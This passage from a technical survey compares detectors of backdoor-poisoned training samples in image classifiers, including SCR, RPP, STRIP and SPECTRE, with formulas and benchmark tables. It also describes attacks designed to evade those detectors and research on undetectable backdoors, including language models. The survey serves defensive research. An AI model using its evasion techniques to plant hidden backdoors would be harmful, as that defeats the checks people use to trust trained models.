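For example, suppose the trusted birds are $(10,0,0)$ and $(0,10,0)$, and a trigger adds 6 to the third feature. With $\lambda = 0$, a clean bird at $(7,3,0)$ is 70% of the first plus 30% of the second, so its residual is zero. Poisoned samples at $(7,3,6)$ and $(2,8,6)$ both leave the residual $(0,0,6)$. Subtracting the class average $(5,5,0)$ instead would leave $(2,-2,6)$ and $(-3,3,6)$, where ordinary variation partly hides the trigger.

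A large residual alone proves little, because 30 trusted birds cannot cover every kind of bird. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two bell-shaped groups, one centred on zero and one on an unknown shift $u_c$:

$$p(r \mid c) = (1-\pi_c)\,\mathcal N(r;\,0, I) + \pi_c\,\mathcal N(r;\,u_c, I).$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of samples in the shifted group. Expectation-maximisation estimates $\pi_c$ and $u_c$ by alternating between assigning samples to groups and updating the groups.

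Clean classes can show small shared shifts as well, so SCR next screens the classes. With $d$ features, the strength of a class's shift is $U_c = \lVert u_c\rVert/\sqrt d$, and SCR examines the class further only if

$$Z_c = \frac{U_c - \operatorname{median}(U)}{\operatorname{MAD}(U)} > 10,$$

where the median and MAD run over all classes. It keeps every sample in the other classes.

Within a suspicious class, a sample's score is the length of its residual along the shared shift,

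$$s_i = \frac{u_c^\top r_i}{\lVert u_c\rVert}.$$

The threshold comes from the trusted samples. SCR reconstructs each of them from the others, scores the residuals in the same way, and takes their mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. With $m$ trusted samples in the class, it flags suspect samples that score above

$$\tau_c = \bar s + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\ \hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/m},$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. With 30 trusted samples, the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three it would lie eight above, too high for many poisoned samples to reach.

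### Disturbing the input

A trigger usually has to work in many different pictures, so a model's response to it tends to survive disturbances that change its response to ordinary content. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to screen incoming images. It blends each image with a series of randomly chosen clean ones and calculates the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model stays confident in one answer. In the paper's demonstration, a clean handwritten 8 blended with other digits received many different labels, but the same 8 with a small square in the corner was always classified as a 7, the target class. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean inputs, STRIP let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. However, it depends on the trigger working on any image. In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, catching 95% of triggered images meant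 flagging 1.8% of clean ones for an ordinary trigger and 75.4% for a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from a particular class. STRIP still flagged 54.2% of clean images even when they blended only with images from that source class, which a real defender would not know.

SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, so a customer can use it on a model that runs on someone else's server. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all pixel values by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting them off at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of these overexposed copies that keep the original label:

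$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\{F(n\cdot x) = F(x)\},$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of factors. Most clean images lose their label as they wash out, while triggered ones tend to keep it. Some clean classes also keep theirs, however, and a defender with a few trusted samples per class can adjust each score using the mean and standard deviation for the predicted class. The mathematical argument for the effect covers a simplified model in which poisoned samples become nearly as numerous as clean ones, so it says little about rare poison.

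### Disturbing the training

Confusion training adds trusted samples to the training data with deliberately wrong labels that keep changing. These labels contradict the ordinary link between what an image shows and its label, so the model has difficulty fitting clean samples. None of the trusted samples carries the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target class remains intact. Samples are therefore suspicious if the model still predicts their given labels. The resulting model resembles HARVEY's reference model, which also learns the backdoor and little else, but here the trusted samples suppress the ordinary task.

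ASSET trains the model with two opposing steps, one that lowers the loss on trusted samples and one that raises it on the suspect data. For clean suspect samples the two effects largely cancel, because these samples resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned samples have no counterpart among the trusted ones, so their loss rises, which makes them detectable. An inner loop tries to concentrate the poison by selecting the most suspicious samples in each small batch. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *RPP* that when poison is rare, some batches contain several poisoned samples and others none, so it is unclear how many to select from each.

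### RPP: random noise and a calibrated threshold

RPP, short for "randomized probability perturbation", adds random noise to an image and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes for input $x$. With $J$ random noise patterns $\epsilon_j$, each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

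$$\Delta P(x) = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \max_k\big|\,p_k(x) - p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\,\big| .$$

If noise lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other class changes by more, that copy contributes 0.5. A low score is suspicious because it suggests something in the image keeps the model's answer stable. Lin and colleagues found that three noisy copies per image were enough. The method works only if the model has already learned the backdoor. On balanced CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, RPP found 88.1% of the poisoned images after 20 passes of training and 98.5% after 100, while the FPR fell from 9.8% to 4.5%.

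The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting limits without assuming any particular distribution. The defender scores $n$ trusted images and chooses an error rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the trusted score in position $\lceil\alpha(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 100 trusted images and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps around the trusted scores. Six of those gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general,

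$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is an average over possible trusted sets, and an unlucky set of 100 can give a considerably higher FPR. Lin and colleagues checked the limit on clean images held out of training, and the FPR stayed below it. In their main experiments on balanced data, however, the FPR exceeded the 6.0% limit in seven of ten attacks, reaching 19.6% in one. This is probably because the model had been trained on the tested images but not on the trusted ones. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, which lowers those images' scores and causes more false alarms.

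RPP was designed for datasets with very unequal class sizes, but it was also compared with twelve other detectors on ordinary CIFAR-10. The table shows average results across the ten attacks for the detectors described above, with each attack weighted equally.

| Detector | Average TPR | Lowest TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 57.1% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 79.3% | 45.1% | 21.2% |
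| ASSET | 81.5% | 52.9% | 14.4% |
| Confusion training | 83.3% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| RPP | 94.9% | 89.0% | 9.1% |

RPP is the most consistent of the five, but it only narrowly beat the two closest competitors outside the table, which averaged about 91% TPR at an FPR of 9.9%. STRIP and confusion training both had their lowest scores on Narcissus, a clean-label attack. ASSET did well on it, finding 92.1% of the poisoned samples with an FPR of 4.3%.

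An FPR of 9.1% means losing many clean images from a large training set. If 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, RPP at its average rates would find about 475 of them and discard about 4,500 clean ones. RPP would also discard roughly one image in twenty from a set with no poison, because its threshold always sits above the lowest few percent of trusted scores.

RPP worked reasonably well against two attacks designed to evade it. In one, the attacker used a weaker trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images, but with an FPR of 15.9%. In the other, the attacker tried to make the model less certain about triggered images by adding noise along with the trigger to a fifth of the attacker's samples and keeping their true labels. RPP had a TPR of 90.0% and an FPR of 6.8%.

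### What RPP's certificate promises

Lin and colleagues call RPP the first certified detector of poisoned samples. The certificate is a condition on the size of the trigger $\delta$, measured as the length of the change it makes to the image. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns the triggered image to the target class. Let $q$ be an upper limit on the probability that it assigns a noisy copy of the same image *without* the trigger to that class, and $\zeta$ an upper limit on the triggered image's RPP score. Their theorem states that the poisoned sample is "guaranteed to be detected" if

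$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \ \ge\ \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.99$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and $q = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 1.62. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white makes a change of length 1.73, which would satisfy the condition.

The theorem assumes that the added noise is Gaussian and that noise always lowers a triggered image's probability of being assigned to the target class. The second assumption held for at least 99.6% of the triggered images in Lin and colleagues' tests. The wider guarantee requires the trusted samples to be clean and to come from the same distribution as the training data, and it covers only attacks with one trigger and one target class. Since $\zeta$ is unknown, they replace it with the detection threshold.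 Checking the condition requires knowing the trigger and the target class, so a defender can evaluate it for simulated attacks but not for unknown poison in a real dataset.

A more serious problem is that the proof establishes the converse of the promised guarantee. It assumes that a poisoned sample has a score of at most $\zeta$ and derives that the trigger must be at least the stated size. This means RPP will miss triggers that are too small, but the proof does not show that a large trigger produces a low score, which a detection guarantee would require. The case for RPP therefore depends on its measured detection rates.

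### Nine detectors compared

Yang and colleagues ran the most recent broad comparison to test SCR. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200), where the other three attacks did not reach the required ASR of 80%. SCR's average TPR was 99.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet, with average FPRs of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. Its lowest TPR across the 30 combinations of attack and dataset was 98.2%. On every dataset, each of the other eight detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned samples in at least one attack. The table shows the TPR for five attacks that exposed different weaknesses.

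| Attack and poisoning rate | SCAn | Beatrix | Confusion training | SPECTRE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, source-specific trigger, 2% | wrong class | 46.5% | 82.7% | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced colour depth, 1% | wrong class | 98.4% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, second image blended in faintly, 1% | 99.6% | 76.8% | 100% | 20.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible trigger unique to each image, 5% | 99.6% | 6.3% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 100% |
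| Tiny ImageNet, clean-label with a visual attribute as trigger, 0.25% | wrong class | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 100% |

SCAn failed on the kind of attack that Tang and colleagues designed it to detect. In their own CIFAR-10 test, with the same 1,000 poisoned and 1,500 cover images that Yang and colleagues used, it raised no false alarms even at a TPR of 99.5%. The two groups used different networks, and Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 300 trusted images instead of 1,000. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SCAn identified the target class in all four attacks with a 5% poisoning rate but in only one of the eight with 1% or 2%, which is consistent with $J_t$ depending on the poisoned share. When it did identify the class, it flagged practically no clean images.

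SPECTRE had an advantage over the others because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Its results on CIFAR-100 are still worse than they look. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 clean images, so a dirty-label attack that poisons 5% of the dataset adds 2,500 images to the target class. SPECTRE's error rates show that it removed about as many images as were poisoned. Removing 2,500 of the 3,000 images at random would catch 83.3% of the poisoned ones, slightly more than SPECTRE's 82.9% in the table. At a 1% poisoning rate, half of the class is poisoned, so robust statistics have no clean majority to rely on. Trusted samples avoid this problem because they show which group is clean.

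The remaining four detectors did no better overall. PSBD, which switches off random neurons and measures how the predictions shift, flagged an average of 19.9% of clean images on CIFAR-10. AGPD, which examines the directions of gradients, found none of the poison in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. FLARE, which combines several layers, averaged only 41.3% TPR on the same dataset. A version of Beatrix with a modified training procedure had the best average TPR of the eight on CIFAR-100, at 68.8%, and confusion training had the best on Tiny ImageNet, at 87.0%.

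### What SCR's results depend on

Yang and colleagues replaced SCR's components one at a time. The table gives average TPR and FPR over all attacks.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 1.96% | 99.9% / 0.43% | 99.8% / 0.23% |
| Subtract the average of all trusted samples | 90.5% / 0.58% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.37% | 88.4% / 0.01% | 65.6% / 0.04% |
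| Subtract only the nearest trusted sample | 18.1% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Score by the size of the residual | 70.2% / 0.72% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |
| No class screening | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

The individual weights matter most on datasets with many classes. Scoring by the size of the residual does badly because it counts deviations in every direction, including those that reflect an unusual clean image. The choice of network made little difference, and average TPR was at least 98.9% for all four networks tested.

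Without screening, about half of all clean images exceed a threshold that only 1% should exceed. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction of the shift to the suspect samples, not to the trusted ones, so even in a clean class it finds some direction in which the suspect samples happen to stand out. Screening prevents these false detections by leaving clean classes alone, and SCR removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets.

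But screening does not correct the threshold within the classes that SCR examines. An FPR of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 is about 950 clean images. If they all came from the target class, as in the one attack for which Yang and colleagues show the screening scores, SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. The same calculation gives more than 40% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although the overall FPR is low because each class is a small part of the data. Retraining on the remaining images still brought the average ASR below 1%.

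SCR also needs many trusted samples. Yang and colleagues varied the number per class from 3 to 50. Detection was poor with very few samples and levelled off at around 30, though larger numbers continued to reduce the FPR. Thirty per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and in face recognition it would mean 30 verified photographs of every person.

Finally, the method assumes a single target class. Its screening step compares each class with the median, so each poisoned class would stand out less if there were several. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. SCAn also compares classes with their median. With 1% of the training set as trusted samples, it began to miss some target classes when Tang and colleagues planted eight or more backdoors with different targets in the traffic-sign data. With 18%, it could handle 21 targets among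 the 43 classes.

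## When poisoned and clean samples look alike to the model

Nearly all the detectors described so far depend on latent separability, either in the representation itself or in something calculated from it. This separability occurs in many attacks, but training doesn't guarantee it, and attackers can choose poisoned samples that weaken it.

### Why the groups usually separate

Let $H_c$ be the set of representations of all training samples labelled $c$. Qi and colleagues state the assumption in two parts: the target class $H_t$ contains separate clean and poisoned clusters, and every other $H_c$ is a single uniform cluster. A defender needs the first part to find the poison and the second to avoid false alarms. The second part was already in doubt because some CIFAR-10 classes split even without poison. Qi and colleagues tested the first part, that the target class must split when it is poisoned.

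They give two explanations of why poisoned samples usually separate from clean ones. The first is that the trigger's signal must outweigh the sample's original features. The last step of a network adds up the evidence for each class, and a car with a trigger still has the features that make it look like a car. If those features put "car" five points ahead of "truck", the trigger must add more than five points to "truck". To work on every car, it must overcome the largest lead in the set. Only poisoned samples contain such a strong signal, so it pushes them away from the clean trucks.

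The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut. It can fit all the poisoned samples with the rule "if the trigger is present, answer truck", without using wheels or cargo beds. The network has then learned two almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training rewards it for giving a clean truck and a triggered car similar representations. Both explanations can be true at once.

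In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity photographs sorted into eight classes, using four kinds of trigger. At three depths in each network, they measured the distance between the clean and the triggered images that the model assigned to the target class, and compared it with the distance between the target class and its nearest neighbouring class. On the celebrity photographs, the distance between clean and triggered images was larger in all 48 combinations of trigger, network and depth, by each of three statistical measures. On CIFAR-10, it was larger in most comparisons.

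### Two attacks that weaken the separation

Qi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set, and ran four defences based on latent separability. They compared six known attacks with two they had designed to weaken the separation, one triggered by a faint overlay and the other by small patches. The table shows the share of poisoned images each defence found, averaged over three runs.

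| Defence | Six known attacks | New overlay attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE's results are the most informative, because the other three defences already had trouble with known attacks. Activation clustering found no poison in two of the six known attacks and about a third of it on average in three others, which probably means it worked in one run out of three. After the model was retrained on the images SPECTRE kept, the overlay attack still succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% without a defence. The patch attack's success rate fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. The silhouette score of the target class was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the known attacks, but only 0.11 and 0.09 for the new ones.

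The new attacks use poison that makes the model rely on ordinary features of the image as well as on the trigger. The trigger's signal no longer dominates, and the simple shortcut no longer fits the data. This also makes the backdoor less reliable. As Qi and colleagues increased the reliance on ordinary features in the overlay attack, the share of poison that SPECTRE found fell from 67% to zero, but the ASR without a defence fell from 89% to 74%. A further increase reduced the ASR to 57%.

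The small number of poisoned images does not explain the result by itself. When Qi and colleagues used an ordinary overlay attack with only 50 images, SPECTRE still found 84% of them.

However, the new attacks depend on using few poisoned images. With 1,000, the defences worked much better, because a trigger that appears often enough leaves a strong signal anyway. Yang and colleagues later tested the overlay attack with 500 poisoned images, and SPECTRE found 83.4% of them. They used a different network and gave SPECTRE extra information, so the number of poisoned images may not account for the whole difference.

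Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the flat boundary that best separated poisoned from clean representations. Under the new attacks, the two groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. A defender cannot fit this boundary without already knowing which samples are poisoned, but a better detector might use the remaining difference. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone could remove it. An attacker who also controls the training can reduce the difference further. Xia and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the two groups together at several depths in the network, and the F1 scores of three detectors fell from 90–100% to 60–70%.

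### Clean-label and frequency-based triggers

A clean-label poisoned sample is harder to detect than a dirty-label one because it lacks features of another class. A poisoned image of a truck labelled "truck" does show a truck, so only the trigger can distinguish it from clean images of trucks.

Lin and colleagues tested defences on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as big as each of the other nine. Spectral signatures found 55.6% of the poison from a simple patch attack but only 8.3% from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Activation clustering found 56.1% and 3.6%, respectively. But clean labels do not always hide poison. SPECTRE found all of it in the clean-label attack that Qi and colleagues tested. That attack makes the images harder to recognise, so the network relies more on the trigger, which probably restores the strong signal.

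Frequency-based triggers weaken the evidence by leaving no patch for a person or a program to find. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the picture to very fine stripes, and this description is called the frequency domain. The trigger slightly changes the strength of a few patterns, which spreads the change thinly over the whole image.

Hammoud and Ghanem's *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports an attack success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1%. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on clean data. The trigger evaded three defences: one that reconstructs likely triggers, one that highlights the part of an image the model relies on, and one that prunes neurons.

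A trigger that is faint in the image can still be obvious in the model's representation, so frequency-based triggers evade defences that inspect the image more reliably than those that inspect the representation. When Yang and colleagues tested a frequency-based trigger on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, eight of their nine detectors found at least 95% of the poisoned samples. On CIFAR-100, however, confusion training and the gradient-based detector AGPD found none. *3S-Attack* (2025) presents a trigger that changes very few frequency components. It escapes a detector trained to recognise suspicious frequency patterns, but activation clustering can still detect it because the activations within the target class differ.

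Frequencies can also reveal poisoned samples. According to *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), many ordinary triggers leave strong high-frequency traces, and a detector that looked for them had an average detection rate of 98.5%. The same paper shows that triggers can be made without these traces. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) describes a detector that instead checks which frequencies most affect the model's answer, since these differ between clean and poisoned samples. This detector also works against some triggers that were not designed in the frequency domain.

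### Looking for the difference elsewhere

Some later detectors do catch the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, change the training so that poisoned samples separate again. Their method finds ten distinctive corner points in each image and counts how many match those in another image. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should have more matches than unrelated clean images. Training then minimises

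$$\sum_i \ell(x_i,y_i)\ +\ \beta\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $f$ the representation and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of two images. The second term pulls the representations of similar images together. To avoid merging ordinary classes, the method sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless the two images are more alike than any trusted images from the corresponding classes. It then flags samples whose representations are unlikely given the trusted samples of their class.

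With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, LFPD found all the poisoned images in both attacks and flagged at most 0.2% of the clean ones. It then trained the model to unlearn the flagged samples, which reduced the attack success rate from 84.4% to 4.8% for the overlay attack and from 66.1% to 6.3% for the patch attack. However, Guo, Demontis and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the best balance of true and false positive rates, and this requires knowing which samples are poisoned. The method also needs a trigger with recognisable corners, so it might miss a smooth one.

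TED, another detector, follows each input through the network and ranks, at every layer, how close it lies to samples of the class that the model finally predicts. A clean image of a truck tends to stay near other trucks, while an image of a car with the trigger starts near the cars and moves towards the trucks. The two attacks by Qi and colleagues blur this difference enough to evade TED. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the class labels to follow the path more precisely and gives more weight to the most informative layers. Mo, Cheng and colleagues report precision above 90% and F1 scores above 85% against both attacks and against stronger versions they designed.

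Combining layers is not enough by itself. *FLARE* (2024) combines unusual activations from all hidden layers, because the layer that most clearly separates poisoned from clean samples varies between attacks. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it found almost none of the poison from the overlay attack. The table shows the TPR for that attack, with poisoning rates of 1% on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

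| Detector | Where it looks for a difference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | activations from all hidden layers | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beatrix | features that occur together | 40.8% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Confusion training | labels that a confused model still predicts | 0.0% | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| AGPD | directions of gradients | 97.0% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| SCR | what remains after subtracting trusted samples | 98.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

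SCR flagged 3.6% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on the other two datasets. AGPD flagged a third of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. RPP, which measures how stable a prediction is under noise, also did fairly well. Lin and colleagues found that RPP caught about 87% of the poisoned images from each attack on the slightly unbalanced CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean images for the overlay and 4.9% for the patches.

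These detectors move the separability assumption to another space, but all of them still depend on it. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines any detector of poisoned samples as two functions. One turns each sample into a measurement, and the other uses that measurement to decide whether to flag the sample. The detector can tell poisoned samples from clean ones only if their measurements differ.

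The same paper introduces confusion training and argues that defenders should create this difference between poisoned and clean samples themselves. Most detectors rely on a difference appearing during ordinary training, but the attacker may have chosen the poison to prevent it. Both confusion training and LFPD use the defender's control over training, which remains after the attacker has fixed the data. Even so, confusion training found none of the overlay poison on CIFAR-10.

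Attackers can also design poison to evade a new measurement once they know about it, as happened with TED. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a detector that tests finished models instead of training samples. The detector accurately identifies models backdoored by the patch attack but misses those backdoored by LOTUS, which gives different groups of poisoned samples different triggers.

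### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Robust statistics can find corrupted samples because it assumes something about the clean ones, for example that they follow a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, and without one a detector cannot distinguish a trigger from any other feature that helps to predict a label.

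As one example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and its label is correct, so it isn't clear why a detector should flag it. In their other examples, an attacker could use a trigger without poisoning any training samples. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to an image makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to classify it as a deer.

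A set of pictures of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from a photographer who likes hats, and the images and labels would be the same in both cases. A detector can distinguish the two cases only if it uses outside information, such as an assumption about the poison. Some defences assume latent separability. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned samples do not help the model to classify clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes also knows what kind of poison it will miss.

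### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success. They define a feature $\phi$ as anything that is either present in an image or absent. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image,

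$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training images. Before poisoning, the trigger should have little effect, so $g(0)$ is low. For the attack to work with $p$ poisoned images, $g(p)$ must be high, and the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger.

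To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the training set. From these they estimated a weight $w_{z,i}$ for each pair of images, which says how much including image $i$ in training raises the output on image $z$. Poisoned images should have large weights for one another, because each helps the model to learn the trigger that the others contain. The detector therefore looks for a group $G$ of $p$ images that makes this quantity as large as possible:

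$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in G}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in G}w_{z,i}-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\notin G}w_{z,i}\Big].$$

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the weights are accurate enough. Finding that group takes too long in practice, and the defender does not know $p$, so their method starts from random groups, swaps images in and out while this improves the result, and repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that keep appearing in the resulting groups get high scores, and the defender usually removes the top-scoring 10%.

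They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four dirty-label and four clean-label. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 10.7% to 75.6% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, they classified at least 83.1% correctly in every case, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did better on triggered images in six of the eight attacks and needed far less computation. However, it assumes poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean ones, and its accuracy on triggered images fell to 71.3% in one of the clean-label attacks.

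The strongest-feature assumption failed at first for one attack. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, a random half of the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The model had already learned the trigger so well from these that adding more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The AUC was 60.9%, compared with at least 97% for the other seven attacks. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised it to 99.3%. The argument for the assumption shows only that the output rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, which may not be the number the detector tests. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing this.

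Their argument rules out a detector that works for every possible dataset and trigger, but it does not show that detecting backdoors is hopeless in practice. A purple square in the corner of 500 photographs is easy to distinguish from most natural features, even if no theorem guarantees it. The proposed detector does not distinguish a backdoor from an innocent feature. On clean data it would still remove the top 10%, probably including images with some strong natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues also did not test it on the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which deliberately weaken the trigger's effect during training.

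### What changes if the attacker trains the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect and that only the holder of a secret key can use. This attacker can manipulate the randomness used in training, but someone who only supplies poisoned data cannot.

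Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot get the same protection by poisoning data if the secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels. A training procedure that plants such a rule is also a method for learning it from labelled examples, and the defender can run it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

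This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because Kaneko assumes that the defender has as many examples as the attacker used, each marked as containing the trigger or not. A defender with a poisoned training set does not know which samples contain the trigger. Kaneko suggests that the marked examples could come from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from investigations after an incident.

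## How much clean data filtering removes

Every detector described so far flags some clean samples by mistake, and clean samples usually far outnumber poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues measured an average TPR of 99.7% and an average FPR of 1.96% for SCR on CIFAR-10. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector with those rates removes about 499 poisoned images and 970 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the images it removes are clean.

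### Precision when poison is rare

In terms of the poisoning rate $p$, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The table applies SCR's average rates to 50,000 images with different amounts of poison.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,985 of 5,000 | 882 | 85% |
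| 1% | 499 of 500 | 970 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 50 of 50 | 979 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 5 of 5 | 980 | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row and removes nearly the same number of clean images, but the number of poisoned images falls. For half of the removed images to be poisoned, the FPR must be about as low as the poisoning rate.

The FPR also depends on the attack. Across the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR's FPR ranged from 0.56% to 5.94%. It was lowest for an attack with a 1% poisoning rate, where about 64% of the removed images were poisoned. It was highest for the source-specific attack, which had a 2% poisoning rate, and only about 26% of the images removed there were poisoned.

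Precision can also make a poor detector look good. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning attacks without a trigger, reports that an outlier filter removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones. The filter did little better than chance, since 40% of the candidates were poisoned and 500 images chosen at random would have included about 200 poisoned ones. Yet its precision of about 50% is higher than the 34% in the table.

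The overall FPR does not show which classes the wrongly removed images came from. The earlier estimate that SCR removes about a fifth of the target class's clean images assumes that they all came from that class. Under the same assumption, the target class would lose about 2,900 clean images in the source-specific attack. Either SCR removed more than half of the target class's clean images in that attack, or it wrongly examined other classes too.

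### Accuracy after retraining

To measure how these losses affect accuracy, Yang and colleagues retrained networks on the data SCR had kept. For comparison, they trained others after removing exactly the poisoned images, as a perfect filter would. As a further control, they removed as many images from each class as SCR had, but chose them at random. The table gives overall clean accuracy, followed by clean accuracy on the target class.

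| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SCR | 94.61% / 92.95% | 74.75% / 86.33% | 63.11% / 85.78% |
| After perfect filtering | 94.87% / 95.26% | 74.62% / 89.89% | 62.98% / 88.22% |
| After random removal | 94.58% / 92.55% | 74.34% / 74.78% | 62.87% / 67.56% |
| Original data, never poisoned | 94.97% / 92.80% | 74.54% / 87.00% | 62.96% / 82.00% |

SCR's overall accuracy is within 0.4 percentage points of both perfect filtering and the original data. On the target class, its accuracy is 2.3 to 3.6 points below perfect filtering across all three datasets, which suggests that the drop is not due to chance.

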